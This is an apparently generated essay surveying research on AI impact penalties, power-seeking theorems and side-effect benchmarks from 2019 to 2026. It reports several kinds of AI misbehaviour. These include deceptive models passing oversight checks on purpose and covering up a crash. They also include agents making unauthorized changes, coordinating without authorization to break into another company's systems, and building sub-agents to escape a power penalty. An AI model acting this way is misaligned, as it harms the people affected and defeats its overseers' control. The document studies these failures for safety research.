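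Barnett himself raised the obvious objection to the deconfusion use. People can claim clearer concepts as a benefit of any research program, so this is no reason to study impact first. He did not want to argue that impact research in particular clears up confusion and then, when challenged, defend only the claim that research in general does. He singled out impact research because it concentrates on one part of the problem, avoiding catastrophes, and because it had made demonstrable progress. He doubted that its vocabulary would ever be as common as "loss function". But the idea is simple enough that people will probably reinvent it as powerful AI approaches, and he thought it better to examine it beforehand.

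Turner defended this use more forcefully in a comment on the post. Turner agreed with critics that, at least for now, a low-impact AI can't do anything really ambitious, but thought this had little to do with the main reasons for excitement about impact research. Turner expected "lovely math" that would let researchers define power formally and prove when and why instrumental convergence occurs, which is the tendency of agents with very different goals to seek the same means, such as money or staying switched on. Since instrumental convergence is a large part of why people fear misaligned AI, this answers the counterargument with a specific result that most research could not be expected to produce.

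But Turner was still working out the details and said that the belief rested partly on private information, so readers could not check it in August 2019. A month later, Bergal found the case for deconfusion uncompelling, which was reasonable given what had been published by then.

### Whether there are really four

Shah took the safety-protocol use to mean limiting an AI during training and the influence-limiter use to mean limiting it afterwards, and could not see what that left for the regularizer use. Barnett replied in the newsletter's comments that the regularizer penalty gradually disappears as the AI learns, whereas an influence-limiter restricts the AI until it is retired. A commenter, presumably Shah, then asked how the regularizer use differed from the safety-protocol use, since the whole period with the penalty could be called "training".

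Barnett at first conceded most of the point. He said the regularizer and safety-protocol uses were very similar and the only real difference was framing. In one case the AI is in a test environment, and in the other it already has autonomy and its makers can no longer test it. He then gave what he considered a much better explanation, based on human evolution. Evolution shaped the human brain, and a baby born with that brain learns as it grows up. Both processes are a kind of training, but the baby learns with machinery that evolution produced. Barnett meant the regularizer use to apply to the baby's learning and the safety-protocol use to apply to the evolution of the brain.

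Lowering λ as the AI gathers evidence about human values is reasonable if the AI's only problem is ignorance, but dangerous if its goal is wrong. A child with a healthy brain may be wrong about what other people want, but experience will correct the mistake, so it makes sense to loosen the rules as the child learns. Someone whose brain gives them no concern for others will also learn what people want, but still won't care. Similarly, a mesa-optimizer could know that people value the vase and still act as though v were 0.

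Shah was right about the penalty itself. The first three uses all subtract λ times an impact measure and differ only in how λ changes over time. But a designer needs different evidence before lowering λ in each case. The regularizer use requires evidence that the AI has learned what people value, and the safety-protocol use requires evidence that it pursues those values. The influence-limiter use requires neither, because λ never falls. These are three separate problems for a designer, so with deconfusion as the fourth use, Barnett's count is fair. A designer who can't tell whether an AI is ignorant of human values or misaligned with them should not lower λ on evidence of learning alone.

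Barnett's list also omits what Shah came to see as the main use of impact penalties, which is to add a layer of defense in case designers try to align an AI and fail. Shah's *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* lists testing protocols, temporary alignment measures and deconfusion as further benefits. The extra layer resembles the regularizer use, except that the penalty never fades. Designers therefore don't have to decide when the AI has learned enough, but the AI faces the same competition as an influence-limited one.

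Barnett wrote in the same comments that the post came out of a brainstorming session and could have been substantially clearer, and that he might add a note that he no longer thought about impact measures this way.

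## What later work showed about each use, 2019 to 2026

### Penalties and inner goals

The safety-protocol use was the first to face a serious objection, which was that a mesa-optimizer may not adopt the penalty as part of its own goal. Evan Hubinger granted that a penalty might happen to make a well-behaved model the easiest one for training to find, but he thought it would be hard to know whether this had worked. He also doubted that a penalty could repair a faulty training objective, because the measure would have to capture nearly everything people care about, and he did not see what such a measure would add.

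Hubinger saw a better use for the mathematics of AUP. Suppose developers could split a model into an objective and a procedure that optimizes whatever objective it is given. They could then check that the objective is acceptable and, separately, that the procedure is value-neutral, meaning that it does not serve some objectives better than others. Let V(y, f) be the value that objective y obtains when procedure f works for it, and V(y, ∅) the value it obtains if f does nothing. Hubinger's measure is

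neutrality = standard deviation, over all objectives y, of V(y, f) − V(y, ∅)

AUP adds up the sizes of such changes, while this formula measures how unequal they are. For example, a procedure might add 5 points to profits when its objective is profit, and 5 points to the quality of public debate when that is its objective. The average gain is 5 and the standard deviation is 0. A second procedure that adds 9 and 1 has the same average gain but a standard deviation of 4. Even an obedient AI using the second procedure would shift the world toward whatever is easy to specify. Hubinger connected this with the slow loss of control that Christiano feared.

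Readers found problems with the formula. Nobody can build a perpetual motion machine, so the objective of building one gains 0 from any procedure, which makes even a fair procedure look biased. A deceptive model might also score well on purpose. Hubinger replied that the check would examine the algorithm inside the model rather than its outputs, but he accepted that a model with long-term aims could still cheat. One critic did not expect anyone to separate optimization cleanly from objectives. The proposal therefore requires a model with a core that people can read, as does Barnett's version of the safety-protocol use.

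Barnett returned to impact measures in a later post on inner alignment, the problem of getting a trained model's own goal to match the training goal. By then he cared more about stopping malicious failures than large accidents. In an example he took from Christiano, a self-driving car's crash might be tragic but acceptable to the people who train the car, while a deliberate cover-up of the crash is not. A value-agnostic measure would probably score the crash higher. Barnett could not see how to separate the two kinds of failure consistently without inferring human values. Turner objected that an AI that does only small things should not need a full specification of human values. This fairly defends the influence-limiter use, but developers testing a possibly deceptive model need to catch the cover-up.

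### The power-seeking theorems

Turner had also moved away from penalties. In an essay on the website TurnTrout that cites Barnett's list, Turner was "not that excited about actually using impact measures to restrain advanced AI systems" and chose deconfusion as the most promising of the four uses. The main evidence for deconfusion was the mathematics Turner had promised in the comments under Barnett's post.

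In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), by Turner and several coauthors, power means roughly an agent's average ability to achieve a wide range of goals. The theorems apply to Markov decision processes with certain symmetries, which many environments have if the agent can be shut down or destroyed. In these environments, most reward functions make it optimal for the agent to stay on and keep its options open.

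A made-up example shows why. An agent can shut down, which leads to one final state, or stay on and then choose among three others. Suppose the reward for each of the four final states is drawn at random from the same distribution. Each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so staying on is optimal three times out of four. Any reward function that favors shutdown can also be turned into one that favors staying on by swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for another state, and there are three such swaps. If the rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, an agent that shuts down can expect 1/2, and an agent that stays on can expect 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws. The difference is a gain in power. AUP penalizes much the same thing when it adds up changes in what the agent could achieve for its auxiliary rewards.

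In the essay, Turner described how a result like this improves an argument. Someone might argue that AI won't seek power because chimpanzees don't try to take over the planet, or that it will because clever animals gain resources. Both arguments are flawed because animals are not optimal agents, and the second also leaves out that evolution favored particular goals. People on either side can instead ask how far the theorem extends to the rewards that designers actually write.

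Bergal had found the case for deconfusion uncompelling, but at that time it rested only on a promise. The theorems are a specific result of impact research, which the case had lacked. Their relevance to actual AI is less clear. In the example, the figure of three-quarters depends on drawing all four rewards from the same distribution, and designers do not choose rewards at random. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* examined whether such theorems support the fear that AI may soon threaten human existence. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* dropped the assumption that agents act optimally. Its results require only that an agent can be redirected toward many different outcomes by changing some parameter, such as its goal.

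### One random goal in a large game

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) moved AUP from the 2019 gridworlds, which had dozens of states, to SafeLife, a game with billions of states. SafeLife builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbors are alive. The agent earns points for creating gray cells in marked areas or removing red ones. Fragile patterns of green cells stand nearby, and the agent can disrupt a moving pattern just by approaching it. The reward ignores the green cells, but a separate score compares their final arrangement with the one that would have developed without the agent.

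The experiment used a single auxiliary reward that nobody designed for the task. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress what the agent saw into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent then trained for a million steps to maximize that number, and this training supplied the Q-values for the penalty. For the last 3.9 million steps, the agent trained on the real task with the penalty subtracted from its reward. On the task with more green cells, training ran for an extra million steps.

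| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Task reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Create gray cells | 27.8% | Higher |
| Create gray cells, with more green cells nearby | 63% | Lower |
| Create gray cells while yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

These are the best results for the influence-limiter use from this period. On three of the four tasks, the AUP agent did less damage without earning less reward, although Shah had doubted that a value-agnostic measure could be both safe and useful. A cruder penalty on any difference from the starting state prevented more side effects than AUP on two of the tasks where nothing moved unless the agent moved it, but the agent earned less reward. When yellow cells kept appearing at random, the agent with the cruder penalty wandered and usually earned nothing.

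SafeLife is still an easier setting than the world Krakovna had in mind, because the compressed number depends only on the cells of the game and cannot track air molecules or anything else nobody cares about. Turner and colleagues also tested the agents on their training levels, and side effects tended to increase as the number of levels grew. They could not fully explain why one auxiliary reward worked so well. They guessed that wrecking a pattern makes many goals harder to achieve, so almost any one goal is enough to detect the damage. But four or eight auxiliary rewards did worse than one, which surprised them.

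The penalty weight rose from 0.001 to 0.1 during training, because an agent that faces a heavy penalty before learning the task stops acting. With a final weight of 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and at higher settings it did not move at all. Barnett's use of an impact measure as a regularizer requires the opposite schedule, with the heaviest penalty when the AI knows least, and his use of one as a safety protocol requires a strong penalty throughout training. In a game it doesn't matter if an agent learns first and becomes careful later. Turner and colleagues warned that their agents could still make serious mistakes while training, which a safety protocol is supposed to prevent.

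### Baseline, measure and weight

All three penalty uses require a designer to choose a baseline, a measure and a weight. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, David Lindner, Kyle Matoba and Alexander Meulemans found that each of these choices was still an unsolved problem.

The stepwise baseline stopped agents from putting the rescued vase back on the belt, but it also removed their incentive to undo the harmful effects of their own actions. An example from Krakovna's later work is a robot that opens the front door to go shopping. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The robot incurs the penalty for the vase when it opens the door, and closing the door afterwards does not cancel that penalty. A good baseline would let the agent undo the steps it took along the way without undoing the result of its task. One idea was to use a causal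 graph to distinguish those steps from the result.

If an impact measure ranks options in the wrong order, changing the penalty's weight, λ, can't fix it. Suppose an AI runs a chemical plant to maximize production, with a penalty for the mass of its waste. One reaction releases a ton of poison, and another, equally productive, releases ten tons of oxygen. The AI will prefer the poison reaction at any positive λ, and will close the plant if λ is very large. AUP could rank the reactions correctly if its auxiliary rewards reflected what the designer values, but then the designer has to specify those values.

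A more capable AI foresees more butterfly effects, which makes it harder to choose the weight on the impact penalty. Krakovna had considered limiting an AI's ability to predict, but Lindner and his coauthors opposed this because an agent needs to predict side effects to avoid them. They suggested treating a high impact score as a reason to ask the designer for feedback. This would suit the regularizer use well, since the AI would gather evidence about human values where its plans make that evidence most useful.

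Two years later, in *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) still considered the weight an open problem. They agreed that impact depends on what people care about, but thought it might be easier to learn than values, partly because, as Armstrong had said, people agree about it more. A designer can also combine several people's judgments cautiously by using the highest impact score anyone gives. These points help answer Filan's worry that a measure with human input would be as hard to build as value learning. Naiff and Goel also described a loophole, first analyzed by Armstrong, that is serious for the influence-limiter use. An agent penalized for gaining power can build a second agent and let it gain the power instead, because the measure counts only what the first agent can do.

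### Turner's later warning about reward

Most of this work treated the reward function as a description of the agent's goal. In 2021 Turner told AXRP that AUP does not engage with inner alignment. A year later, Turner rejected that view of the reward function in *Reward is not the optimization target*. During training, a reward signal strengthens or weakens whatever computation led to the behavior, which does not imply that the trained model's goal is reward. Turner's test was whether a model would reliably choose reward without eating pizza over eating pizza without reward, and Turner strongly disagreed with people who expected very capable models to do so.

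Turner later added a note to the essay on Barnett's four uses, calling its treatment of reward "a misconception that can seriously damage your ability to understand how AI works". Turner also criticized the first power-seeking paper for strongly making the same mistake, and came to regard optimal policies as a misleading way to think about alignment. The paper's theorems remain true, but they describe agents that training may never produce.

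The warning affects all three uses of the penalty. The vase calculations assume an agent that weighs its reward against λ times the penalty whenever it acts. But if the penalty was used only during training, λ is not a setting inside the model.

- For the regularizer use, lowering λ changes what further training will reinforce, but the old caution may persist, or may never have covered the situations that matter.
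- For the safety-protocol use, setting λ to zero at deployment does nothing if training has ended. The agent may go on avoiding vases out of habit, though the habit could fail in an unfamiliar room.
- For the influence-limiter use, a penalty that stayed on throughout training does not keep working afterwards, so it is not the lasting restraint that Barnett described.

People disagree about how widely this applies. In September 2023 Turner added a note that the post is about model-free policy-gradient training, in which the agent adjusts its behavior directly without planning in a model of the world. The SafeLife agents trained with PPO, an algorithm of this kind. The writer Gwern argued, in an exchange recalled in *when is reward ever the optimization target*, that a broad range of learning algorithms do optimize reward. The problem also does not arise for an agent that computes the penalty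 each time it chooses an action and bases its choice on the result.

### Corrigible agents and office assistants

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, made an impact penalty one part of a larger design. The agent has five separate scores, in order of priority: deferring to humans, keeping the off-switch working, telling the truth, having low impact, and doing the task. The low-impact score is a version of AUP for agents that are uncertain about the state of the world. The scores' weights must be far enough apart to maintain the order of priority.

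The arithmetic for the last two is simple. If task scores lie between −B and B, an action can gain at most 2B on the task. An action that loses c on impact is therefore never worth it if

(weight on impact) · c > (weight on task) · 2B

With B = 1 and c = 0.5, the weight on impact must be more than four times the weight on the task. This answers Vaniver's objection that a faulty goal could overvalue some option enough to outweigh a correctly measured impact. It also gives the influence-limiter use a smaller role. The penalty restrains the task, but deference comes first if the operators' instructions conflict with low impact, so an agent cannot refuse a shutdown on the grounds that shutdown would change too much.

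Nayebi proved that if the agent learns each score with only a small error and plans nearly optimally, the chance of a safety violation stays below a bound. Designers must still measure impact accurately, which Krakovna and Filan thought was the hardest part. Nayebi suggested computing AUP from distances between a language model's internal states. This is workable for conversations of about 4,000 tokens (word fragments), but Nayebi listed agents that work for hours with tools as a remaining challenge. The proof also does not show how much useful work an agent can do if low impact always takes priority over the task. The adjustable penalty weight in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* resembles the regularizer use, but it responds to observed outcomes rather than to how much the AI has learned about human values.

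By 2026 companies were giving language models access to email, calendars and code, and researchers could count side effects in ordinary work. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduced SABENCH, a set of 201 office tasks, and ran 11 models once on each task. In one task, the user asks the agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, but Alice has sent two messages with that subject, so the agent should ask which one to forward. Each task comes with a list of changes the user has authorized, which a program compares with the changes the agent made.

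The agents made unauthorized changes in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal. An evaluation that measured only success would have missed the changes in those successful runs. Excluding ambiguous requests, like the one about Alice's email, lowered the rate for successful runs to 4.1%. Across all runs, the rate ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus.

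These numbers count breaches of permission, which AUP doesn't measure. A needless comment on a support ticket counts as a breach even if it changes nobody's ability to do anything, while an authorized email that ends a business partnership does not. The list of authorized changes also contains information about human wishes that a value-agnostic measure lacks, so the program can distinguish the right email from the wrong one even when both look equally harmless. SABENCH therefore shows that agents with narrow jobs need some limit on side effects, but it doesn't test whether an impact penalty would provide one. It did test telling agents to ask for confirmation. On 115 of the tasks, this reduced breaches by 52 to 71 percent in three models, but also lowered the share of completed tasks by 13 to 17 percentage points.

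Barnett had admitted that harm before deployment was hard to picture. It became easier to picture in August 2026, when OpenAI reported that its agents had coordinated without authorization during an evaluation and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026), in *The Helpful Agent Problem*, tested a penalty on language models directly. Two agents own different files in a shared code repository. An agent that needs a change in the other's file must ask a reviewer, but the reviewer stops responding. The file's owner often makes the change anyway, as a favor. Absent teams also depend on some of the files. In the tasks that tested the penalty, the obvious change breaks another team's service, but a more careful one doesn't. For example, the owner can raise a page-size limit from 100 to 1,000 for everyone, or add a separate limit for the agent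 that needs it.

The penalty was a rule in the agents' instructions, so it did not have to be trained into a model. Every agent lost 10 points for each test that failed on an absent team's service. Without the penalty, agents did favors in 77.5% of tasks, and 43.9% of those favors caused harm. With it, they did favors in 70.5% of tasks, and 24.1% of those favors caused harm. The requesting agent also succeeded less often, in 70.5% of tasks instead of 77.5%.

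Multiplying these figures gives the rates per task. Harmful favors fell from 34% of tasks to 17%, while safe favors rose from about 43% to 54%. Most of the drop in harmful favors therefore came from agents finding a safer way to help, and the rest from agents helping less. Safety and usefulness conflicted less here than in Shah's example of an agent that never acts. A related test did produce that extreme. When the instructions told agents to change only what their own task needed, they did no favors, and the requesting agents completed none of their tasks.

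This is encouraging for the influence-limiter use, but the evidence is limited. The experiment with the penalty covered one model and 20 runs of ten tasks each, and the penalty relied on tests that already encoded what the absent teams needed. The agents also received reports of the harm along with the lost points, so the reports may explain much of the effect. When Choudhury and colleagues removed the penalty and told agents which of their earlier changes had broken something, only 20.7% of favors caused harm, and agents did favors in 87% of tasks.
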